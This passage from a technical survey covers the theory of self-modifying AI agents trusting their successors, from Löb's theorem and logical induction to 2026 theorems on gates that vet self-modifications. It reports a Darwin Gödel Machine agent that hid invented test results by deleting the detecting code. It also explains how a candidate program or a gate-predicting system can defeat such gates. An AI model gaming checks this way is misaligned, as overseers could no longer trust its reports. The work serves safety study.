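Suppose the agent's goal is to avoid disaster for κ steps. A successor with the same theory will act only if it has proved that its action is safe for κ steps. From this, the agent can conclude only that the successor's action will be safe for κ − 1 steps. But the successor acts one step later, so the agent's own safe step plus those κ − 1 steps makes κ. The agent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself. Since the reasoning works for any value of κ, an outside observer can conclude that the system will be safe for any number of steps.

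In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a reflection principle to HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in a logic called HOL. The principle lets users infer φ from the fact that φ has a proof. To justify it, they assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set that HOL cannot prove to exist, and used it to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in this model, and from that they could infer φ itself. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the principle covers only proofs that don't use the large-cardinal assumption. They also extended the method to implement model polymorphism by assuming an infinite series of large cardinals.

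*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, which reports on a MIRI workshop, concludes that researchers had technically solved both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but that the solutions were by no means satisfactory. It describes two further problems:

- An agent runs out of memory and writes a theorem it has proved in a notebook. A week later, it can infer from the note that it once proved the theorem, but it can't infer that the theorem is true.
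- An agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself take an action in the same situation. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it can't conclude that the action is safe and save itself the work. Model polymorphism lets it trust copies about future decisions, but not about the present one.

A reader doubted that an agent should imitate its copy. If someone reliable told such an agent that it was about to take a certain action, the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. As with the button, no one would have actually checked whether it was safe. The post now requires the copy to have reached its decision without imitating anyone.

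### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics of this research pointed out that software engineers routinely prove facts about programs by writing ones that are easy to analyse, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method. A self-modifying agent could likewise consider only successors that are easy to analyse. For instance, it could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and check which groups a new program might move the world between.

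This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that undecidability makes verification hopeless, but it doesn't address the Löbian obstacle, which arises even if the successor is an exact copy whose code the agent understands completely. The agent lacks the premise that whatever T proves is true, and simpler code doesn't supply it. The critics' method does help if the successor doesn't act on proofs, or if the agent can check each of its actions directly.

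Defenders of the research replied that an agent cannot directly check every later version. The first agent may build a second, which builds a third, and so on to the millionth, whose design the first could not understand and cannot analyse before it is written. The first agent can argue only that each version will build a safe successor because its own predecessor made sure that it would, and this argument needs the missing premise.

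The critics also observed that people predict their own behaviour and change their minds without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein responded to this kind of objection in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She argued that people change very little compared with an agent that can redesign itself completely, and that an agent which rewrites itself billions of times needs extremely high confidence in each rewrite. An agent would need to keep the risk of each rewrite to about one in 100 billion to have a 99% chance of getting through a billion of them. Fallenstein thought that only machine-checked proofs could give that much confidence about situations nobody can test.

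Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested instead using a statistical tool called a martingale, which can limit the total risk over a very long time even if there is some randomness at every step. Fallenstein accepted that this is more flexible but thought the agent would still need very high confidence in most of its rewrites. Yudkowsky explained the advantage of proofs here when he announced the tiling paper. If the axioms are true, every valid proof from them has a true conclusion, so a billion proofs are as reliable as one.

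This advantage depends on the axioms being true of the world, and the number of rewrites is also an assumption. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agents evolved in at most 80 rounds of changes. An agent that makes only a few changes can accept a much larger risk with each one.

In the discussion of the announcement, a commenter objected that the paper's model was only one of countless ways to represent a self-improving AI, and that one could equally well start from a chess program that adjusts its own strategy or from the Chinese economy. The commenter therefore thought work on this model was very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky replied that researchers can use even a crude model to state exactly what they cannot yet do. He argued by analogy that knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but that nobody could build it without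 knowing at least that.

The critics were right that self-improving programs could make progress without solving the problem, since the systems researchers later built rely on tests. The obstacle remains for an agent that acts only on proofs and wants its successors to do the same. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

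## Trusting a successor through probability instead of proof (2013 to 2026)

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. People rarely need certainty to trust someone, and will let a surgeon operate if they are confident enough. In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem, which causes the problem for agents that need proofs, does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such an agent would trust its successors. Theorems showing this appeared in 2025, but they rest on strong assumptions.

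### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to a sentence φ, and suppose that the agent's theory T can describe P. For probabilities, Löb's theorem would read:

if T proves "if P(φ) is at least 99%, then φ", then T proves φ.

Let φ be 0 = 1. T refutes this sentence, so T can show that its negation has a probability close to 1. If T also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, then T proves that P(0 = 1) is below 99%. T therefore proves the sentence "if P(0 = 1) is at least 99%, then 0 = 1", because it refutes the condition. But a consistent T does not prove 0 = 1.

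The same argument does not work for proofs. A sentence and its negation cannot both have high probability, but both can have proofs if the theory is inconsistent. T would therefore have to infer "0 = 1 has no proof" from "0 = 1 has a refutation", and that would be a proof of Con(T).

Löb's derivation fails at the step from □L to □□L. If P(L) is at least 99.1%, the agent can be almost certain that P(L) is at least 99%, but it may not be certain of the exact figure. Each time the agent reflects on its own probabilities, it loses a little precision. The derivation therefore establishes only "if P(L) is at least 99.1%, then φ", but completing the proof requires the same statement with 99%.

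The agent still cannot trust everything it finds probable. Suppose T proved "if P(φ) is at least 99%, then φ" for every φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 99%. If P(G) were at least 99%, G would be true, so P(G) would be below 99%. T therefore proves that P(G) is below 99%, and so proves G. But because G is a theorem, T also proves that P(G) is at least 99%, which makes T inconsistent.

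*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) attributes such contradictions to combining factivity (whatever has probability 1 is true) with necessitation (whatever has a proof has probability 1). Fano and Graziani also combined these two principles. Theories of self-referential truth face a similar choice, and logicians have developed one family that rejects factivity and another that rejects necessitation.

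An agent that reasons with probabilities can give up factivity, the inference from its successor's confidence in φ to the truth of φ, without losing much. It only needs something like "given that my successor is 99% confident of φ, I am about 99% confident of φ".

### A probability function that describes itself

To hold such an opinion, an agent must assign probabilities to statements about probabilities. A similar problem with truth suggests this may be difficult. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language, because the definition would yield a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. One response is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language. Another is to call some sentences neither true nor false, but then many harmless sentences also lose their truth values.

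Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a third response in 2013, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They added a symbol for probability to the language instead of one for truth. They required P to be coherent, meaning that it obeys the ordinary laws of probability, and to give every theorem of T probability 1. P should also be right about itself. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* begins with the obvious way to say this, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

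a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No P satisfies this principle. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 1. If P(G) < 1, then the principle implies that P assigns probability 1 to the statement "P(G) < 1". That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and the principle implies that P(G) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

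The four authors therefore kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is now certain of its own values to any desired precision, but need not be certain of the exact values. Suppose G is true exactly when P(G) is below 30%. If P(G) were below 30%, P would be certain that G is true, and if P(G) were above 30%, P would be certain that G is false. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly 30%. P is certain that P(G) lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but assigns a 30% probability to P(G) being below 30%.

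They proved that such a P exists for every consistent theory T to which they add the symbol. The proof assigns to each coherent function the set of all coherent functions that describe its values correctly in the sense of the weaker principle. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's, guarantees that some function belongs to its own set and so describes its own values correctly. The proof provides no program for calculating P.

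P also cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the weaker principle in general. Let G be the sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 1. The first half of the argument above shows that the principle implies P(G) = 1. If P assigned probability 1 to the principle and to its own coherence, it would also assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) = 1. That statement implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, which contradicts P(G) = 1.

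### The button again

Fallenstein and Soares reported that an approach based on probabilities had run into the procrastination paradox. To see how, suppose each version of an agent can press a button or leave it to later versions. Let φₙ be the sentence "some version presses the button at step n or later". Version n waits if P(φₙ₊₁) is at least 99%, and presses the button otherwise.

1. Suppose that P(φₙ₊₁) is below 99% for some n.
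2. If a version presses at step n + 2 or later, it also presses at step n + 1 or later. So P(φₙ₊₂) is below 99% as well.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain that P(φₙ₊₂) is below 99%.
4. P is therefore certain that version n + 1 presses the button, so P(φₙ₊₁) = 1. This contradicts line 1.

Hence P(φₙ₊₁) is at least 99% for every n. Every version waits, and the button stays unpressed for ever.

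P is coherent but assigns a probability close to 1 to a false statement, "somebody will eventually press the button." The laws of probability allow this because no finite list of versions that waited can refute the statement. Replacing proofs with probabilities avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but an agent can still trust its successors too much.

### Prices on sentences

A program cannot use an uncomputable probability function. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. The algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences of arithmetic and revises them as it runs.

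Ordinary probability theory does not allow this sort of uncertainty. It requires complete confidence in every theorem, even if nobody has found a proof. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π is either even or odd, and a coherent reasoner must already be certain which. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to describe a reasoner that can sensibly give each possibility a probability of 50% until it has done the calculation.

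"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and a price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it may have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. Once the theorem is published, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents per day without risking anything more. A trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 together.

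A trader's holdings on a given day have one value for each assignment of truth values that is compatible with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. An efficient trader may compute for longer each day, but its running time on day n must grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

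Traders must also change their orders continuously as prices change. Otherwise, they could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and no price would balance their orders. With continuous orders, a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 does neither at some price in between.

The algorithm runs through all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into a single firm that includes more traders every day. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Simon used the same theorem to find a prediction that stays correct after a pollster announces it.

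### What the prices reveal about a theory

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of logical inductors from the claim that nobody can exploit them. For example, if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and the price of each theorem is $1.

The prices also become reasonable long before the sentences can be proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes a very long time to run, and PA can prove this for each input separately but not for all inputs at once. For all large enough n, a logical inductor's probability for "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is close to 1 by day n, although running the program might take until day 2ⁿ. An agent can satisfy the Vingean principle in this way, by becoming confident that its successor's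 decisions will stay within safe bounds without working out what those decisions will be.

The same result applies to consistency. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows, and consider the sentence

"no proof in PA of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer."

If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences, and a logical inductor over PA learns to give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n. It learns to trust stronger theories, such as ZFC, in the same way if they are consistent. Assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction would achieve the same result, but a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists one inconsistent theory per day, the probability the inductor gives by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradiction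 is far too long to find in time.

The probability of Con(PA) itself converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because a logical inductor stays uncertain about any sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove. The agent can still adopt Con(PA) as an axiom by conditioning its probabilities on it, which gives a logical inductor over PA plus Con(PA). But it could adopt ¬Con(PA) in the same way, so the method does not protect the agent from choosing a consistent but false axiom.

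A different algorithm would not remove all of this uncertainty, because incompleteness limits probabilities as well as proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also approach certainty about every true claim of the form "for every x, ψ(x)". An agent may therefore become very confident that its successor will not delete a file within f(n) steps, for any computable f, while its probability that the successor will never delete the file does not approach 1.

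### Self-knowledge and self-trust

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The inductor learns to tell with near certainty, on day n itself, whether the probability it assigns to φₙ that day is between, say, 60% and 70%, provided the probability isn't too close to either endpoint.

It needs a margin of error because of sentences like "the probability of this sentence on day n is below 80%". The inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge to 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by predicting whether a given day's probability is just above or just below it. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a brain scanner much like McCullough's, except that the person may answer with a probability, which can hover around 80%.

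Logical inductors also trust their future probabilities. Roughly, for any probability p and a later day that a program can calculate,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, an inductor may currently assign φ a low probability. Yet conditional on its someday assigning φ more than 95%, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. It also doesn't expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction, because it would already have adjusted them to account for any change it expected. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from reasoning this way.

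Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call this strong trust in the inductor's own reasoning. The inductor should not defer to its later self when φ is the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 50%", because φ is false whenever that probability is 50% or more. The theorem allows for this exception with a condition that takes effect gradually near the threshold. An inductor that knows only that its later probability will be extremely close to 50% will give φ about 50%.

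A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only a later self that runs the same algorithm with more time and more theorems. It does not imply that the agent will trust a replacement algorithm of its own design. The agent could try to learn whether the replacement's answers are reliable, as it learns any other pattern, but it would first need a long record of them.

### Guarantees without a date

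All of these results hold in the limit. They imply that the errors shrink towards zero, but they don't give a day by which the errors will be small. A logical inductor may give absurd answers on any finite number of days, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable.

Suppose we had a computable function that took a theorem φ and a margin, such as 1%, and gave a day after which the probability of φ always exceeds 99%. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

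- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a margin, and a day after the promised one, on which the probability of φ has not come within that margin of 1.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its probability converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, so there is no such function.

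The theorems about self-knowledge and self-trust concern endless sequences of questions, which leaves a large gap for an agent that has to decide at a particular time whether to install a single rewrite. The agent might make its worst mistake early on, and it could not learn from it if the rewrite destroyed the agent. The algorithm is also extremely slow and has no method for choosing what to reason about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

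### When an agent has no wish to change itself

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preferences. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. This definition can apply to an agent and its later self, to people and an AI system, or to an AI system and the people who may want to switch it off.

Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. The standard example involves Omega, a perfect predictor who flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the flip, the expected value of being someone who pays is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will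 refuse, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

A policy π gives an action for every observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to take certain actions in response to later observations. The effective policy, eff(π), produces the same outward behavior as π without any self-modification. Suppose a robot's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it turns left on Tuesday. Under the effective policy, it only pretends to rewire itself on Monday but still turns left on Tuesday.

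The main assumption, policy fairness, is that the utility an agent expects from a policy depends only on the policy's effective behaviour. If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), the agent expects the same utility from π₁ and π₂. Some assumption like this is necessary, because otherwise an environment could give agents less utility just for not modifying themselves.

In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility. The theorem is that, under policy fairness, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Here is the proof:

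1. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Then eff(π) contains no self-modifications.
2. The effective policy of eff(π) is eff(π) itself, so π and eff(π) have the same effective policy.
3. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility. So π is not better than every policy without self-modification.

The agent may still modify itself if it is indifferent to the change. The model also omits the usual reason for self-improvement, thinking better or faster. An upgrade that only doubled the agent's speed would not help it in this model, because it already finds the best policy, however much calculation that takes.

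Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so no part of the agent has to trust another. Planning everything at once conflicts with the Vingean principle, and no real agent could do it.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect. It chooses one action at a time, while uncertain about what it will do in other situations, and this can go wrong. Suppose you must press a red or green button twice, and somebody erases your memory of the first choice between presses, though you know which attempt you are on. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If you think your other self presses green with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so you press red when q is below one third. Both selves may do this, although both would be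 better off with green, so a self-modification that forced them to press green would be attractive.

The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore also assumes policy coordination, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of its actions, taken alone, also looks at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, its effective policy would be equally good overall by fairness. By coordination, the effective policy's action in the same situation, which is not a self-modification, would then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, so the preference could not be strict.

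This result doesn't satisfy Demski and colleagues either. They think the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, rather than because of how it decides.

### A theorem closer to real trust

Their third theorem gives the agent something to reason about. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but need not know what the later self will do. Each self-modification may change the response to only one other observation, and cannot force further self-modifications. The argument compares values step by step:

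1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to do so when the later self would take the forced action anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now, without self-modification, and an action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if it knows only that its later self will choose its part of the best combination, whatever that part is.
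4. The later self's own rule will in fact choose that part. This is another coordination assumption.
5. The agent knows that its later self follows this rule, so it can get the same value now without modifying itself.

Line 3 is the weak point. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent need not predict the later action, but its estimate of the action's value must be either as accurate as if it could, or too high. They think this almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The framework of Christiano and his co-authors could supply these consistently, but no real agent could compute them.

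They expect that better theorems will allow more kinds of self-modification, though not all. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any time it has seen only finitely many of the consequences.

Logical induction is the natural way to make these agents computable, but it fits badly with UDT, because a UDT agent follows the commitments it would have made at the start, when a logical inductor's probabilities may be nonsense. The agent should therefore use some of what it learns later. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should use them, and refuse to pay when the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the payment instead depends on the agent's average behavior over all the practice flips it might have seen,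 the agent should ignore them.

An agent should presumably treat the results of its own thinking similarly, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what counts as an observation when the agent has only thought for longer. Sam Eisenstat proposed using the inductor's complete list of probabilities as the observation. A sentence that states the whole list is too long to be on the list, so Eisenstat added rules for assigning probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that more rules of this type would lead to a better theorem.

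### Is such a theory needed?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle disappears without any of this. No agent can prove from first principles that its reasoning fits the world, just as nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. Instead, the agent believes that its logic L is sound, tests that belief against experience, and revises it if it fails. The belief is not an axiom of L, but it lets the agent accept proofs in L from anyone, including its successor.

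A commenter replied that such an agent trusts agents that use L, but has no reason to trust agents that also act on the belief that L is sound, even though it is one itself. If the belief covered itself as well, the contradiction would return. The author answered that the successor doesn't need the belief. This is true if the successor only carries out proofs in L, but giving it L without the belief is the first step down a chain of weaker theories. A successor that has to approve its own successors would need the belief too. Testing trust is a good idea, but the agent still needs a rule for how confident to be after the tests, and logical induction is an attempt to provide one.

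A MIRI researcher defended the work on other grounds in a reply to the funder Open Philanthropy. The researcher argued that even an advanced AI not based on logic will face problems where it cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows, and that a theory of reasoning under that limitation could help people understand how such an AI works.

Much of this work would matter less if the system's learning algorithm stayed fixed. A system may become very capable by learning, without having to approve a new way of learning. Its designers could then try to show that this one algorithm leads to acceptable behaviour. Logical induction offers some support for this approach, since its self-trust theorem applies to an algorithm that never changes.

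But even if the training algorithm never changes, the model it produces might pursue goals of its own and look for ways to modify itself or build a better successor. A proof about what the algorithm would eventually learn would not rule this out before then. The assumption of a fixed algorithm is also becoming less realistic for the software around the models. The *Hyperagents* system of 2026, for instance, can already rewrite the procedure it uses to generate its own improvements.

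## Which self-modifications an automatic gate can check (2025 to 2026)

A system that rewrites its own procedure for generating improvements needs a way to decide which rewrites to install. Developers usually automate this decision with a gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. The gate may be a set of tests, a second model that reviews the code, or a proof checker. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Brian Moser and four colleagues worked out what such a gate can guarantee.

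In their model, an agent is a program, such as a language model together with the code that runs it. A score measures how good each program is, though it may be impossible to compute. Replacing the current agent is an improvement if the new program has a higher score. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The first theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

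### A candidate that reverses the verdict

To keep the proof simple, Moser and colleagues use a score that depends on a single question. A program scores 1 if it answers 1, and it scores 0 if it gives any other answer or never stops. Suppose the current agent answers 0, and somebody proposes replacing it with this program:

```
def candidate():
    if gate(current_agent, candidate) == "accept":
        return 0
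    return 1
```

1. The gate always halts, so `candidate` halts too, and returns 0 or 1.
2. If the gate accepts `candidate`, the program returns 0. It is then no better than the current agent, so the gate is not sound.
3. If the gate rejects `candidate`, the program returns 1. It is then an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

This is the same construction as `contrarian`, with a gate in place of the predictor. Kleene's recursion theorem ensures that `candidate` can refer to its own text. Like the argument about predictors, this one does not depend on incompleteness.

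The same proof works for any score that depends only on what programs do and ranks at least one program above another, such as the average reward in some environment or the success rate on a benchmark. Better specifications don't remove the problem, because the gate fails even if the score is exactly right.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is old. Once we fix the current agent, "better than the current agent" is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem already implies that no program can decide it. They claim no new techniques, only a precise model for stating the guarantees. They also formalised their three main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

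They do think their proof has an advantage over Rice's theorem because it produces a specific program on which a given gate fails. But one can also extract such a program from the usual proof of Rice's theorem, so the advantage is small. Their result about search adds more.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

The second theorem is that no procedure that always halts can pick an improvement from every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. Such a procedure might have been enough for a developer, who may not need a verdict on every possible change.

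The proof uses a list whose first entry is a program that runs the search procedure on that list. This program returns 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise. Every other entry is a copy of the current agent. If the procedure picks the first entry, that program is no better than the current agent. If it doesn't, the first entry is an improvement, and the procedure has either picked a copy of the current agent or wrongly reported that the list contains nothing better.

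A gate that halts however its coin tosses fall cannot use them to escape the first theorem. Suppose it gives the right verdict on each proposal with a probability of at least two thirds. It can go through only finitely many sequences of tosses for a given proposal, so an ordinary program could try them all and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts. By accepting whenever this probability is at least one half, the program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

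Keeping the gate's code secret makes the program that defeats it harder to write, but that program still exists, so the gate still lacks the guarantee. Secrecy also tends to become less effective, because a system that sees which of its proposals are accepted can learn to predict the gate's decisions. If the gate keeps a record of earlier proposals, the program that defeats it changes after each one, but there is always such a program. Dividing the work among several agents, with one writing proposals and another reviewing them, doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate the whole group.

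A gate that asks a person is not a program, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. Moser and colleagues conclude that human judgement is one of the things their theorems leave open. But asking a person may help less than it seems to. If some program gives the same answers as the person, a candidate can run that program and do the opposite, as in Charlesworth's `blind_spot`. People also make mistakes about much simpler programs, and many changes are too long for anyone to read.

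### What time limits restore

The third theorem is a positive result. Suppose the gate tests at most 100 proposals, runs each for at most a million steps, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then try them all. It will never pick a program that isn't an improvement, and it will find an improvement if there is one on the list. Both guarantees concern a bounded score, which counts an answer only if it arrives within the million steps.

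`candidate` can no longer make the gate's verdict wrong. To reverse that verdict, it has to run the gate, which simulates `candidate` for up to a million steps. `candidate` runs out of time before it can answer, so its bounded score is 0 and the gate is right to reject it.

A gate may calculate a longer limit for a more complicated program, as long as it sets that limit before it starts checking. The impossibility result applies again when the score depends on what a program does after every limit the gate has set.

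The theorem also covers agents that interact with an environment, but only if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a limit on the agent's computing time at each step. The probabilities and rewards must also be fractions that a program can calculate. If they can be arbitrary real numbers, the gate can approximate two scores to any precision but may never be able to determine whether they are equal. It could then accept only improvements larger than some fixed margin.

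Under all these assumptions, the gate can calculate the agent's expected reward exactly by working through every possible course of events. This soon becomes impractical. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ courses of events, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years.

### Higher scores from worse agents

Time limits introduce a different problem. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score is the number of tasks that an agent eventually solves. The bounded score counts only the tasks it solves before the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents of the following kind:

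| Version | Tasks solved in time (bounded score) | Tasks solved late | Tasks never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each version solves one more task quickly but no longer solves another that its predecessor solved slowly. The gate accepts every change because the bounded score rises each time, but the final version solves only half the tasks that the first one solved. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate.

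This is a real loss only if a late answer has some value. If it does, developers can detect the loss by occasionally testing with a much longer time limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend. They do not determine how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

The construction is artificial, and it is mild in that the true score can never be lower than the bounded score, because any task solved within the time limit counts toward both. A bounded score of 5 means that the agent solves at least five tasks. Many tests don't guarantee such a minimum. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an agent was scored on whether it avoided inventing test results, and it got a perfect score by removing the code that would have exposed the invented ones.

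### Giving up completeness

Since a gate cannot be both sound and complete, a cautious developer can choose a sound one and accept that it will reject some good changes. The standard way to do this, as in the Gödel machine, is to require every proposal to include a proof, in a sound theory, that the new program has a higher score. Checking a proof always halts, and a sound theory proves nothing false, so the gate never accepts a bad change.

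Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A program could list every change the gate accepts by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list every improvement by adding the missed ones to that list. No program can do this, because it would have to recognise all the current agents that score 0, including those that run forever without answering.

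But suppose again that the current agent plainly answers 0. Any better program answers 1 at some point, and the record of its run proves this. The gate therefore accepts every improvement on this agent if somebody supplies that proof. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, where the gate has to decide without being given a proof.

This gate even accepts a version of `candidate`. To consult the gate, the program has to submit a specific proof that it is an improvement. That proof cannot be valid, because if the gate accepted it, the program would return 0 and the proof's conclusion would be false. The gate therefore rejects the proof, and the program returns 1. The record of that run is a different, valid proof that the program is an improvement.

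The gate misses improvements when the score depends on an event never happening, such as a file being deleted. Incompleteness then prevents the agent from making a safe change, as it does in the Gödel machine.

### Does safety survive self-modification?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues for the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can certify that a genuinely general system will stay safe as it modifies itself. On this argument, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and is therefore no longer general, could be certified.

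The central theorem concerns a fixed method of self-modification, which turns every program into a successor. Safety is some property of a program's input-output behaviour. The main assumptions are:

- A successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour.
- The method turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

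Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which is non-trivial because the program that never returns anything keeps its status, while the safe program that becomes unsafe does not.

The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can tell us whether its successor will be. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every possible input, and the modification stops it from answering any input except 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers no is correct. The theorem holds in this example only because we may be unable to tell whether the current program is safe.

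For some other methods, the inference does lead to a true conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 1 to the input 0, and the modification makes it treat the input 0 as it used to treat the input 1. Even if we know that the current program is safe, we don't know how it treats the input 1, and no algorithm can find this out for every program.

The larger problem is that "no general system can have a certificate" doesn't follow from "no algorithm can do this for all programs". Designers can choose a program that comes with a proof. For example, suppose a system consists of a learning program of any complexity and a short final step that removes every command to delete a file. The system can rewrite the learning program any number of times, but it can't change the final step. One short proof then shows that no version will send a command to delete a file.

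Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem doesn't apply to a system limited to certain permitted changes, but argues that such a system loses some of its capacity to improve itself. That is true, though the loss may be small if the restriction covers only a few lines of code. The paper counts a system as general only if it can modify itself without restriction, so the conflict between safety and generality is partly a matter of definition.

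The paper also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot help. A supervisor that could check a general system would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. But checking a proof about a program can be much easier than doing what the program does. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof about a million-line program.

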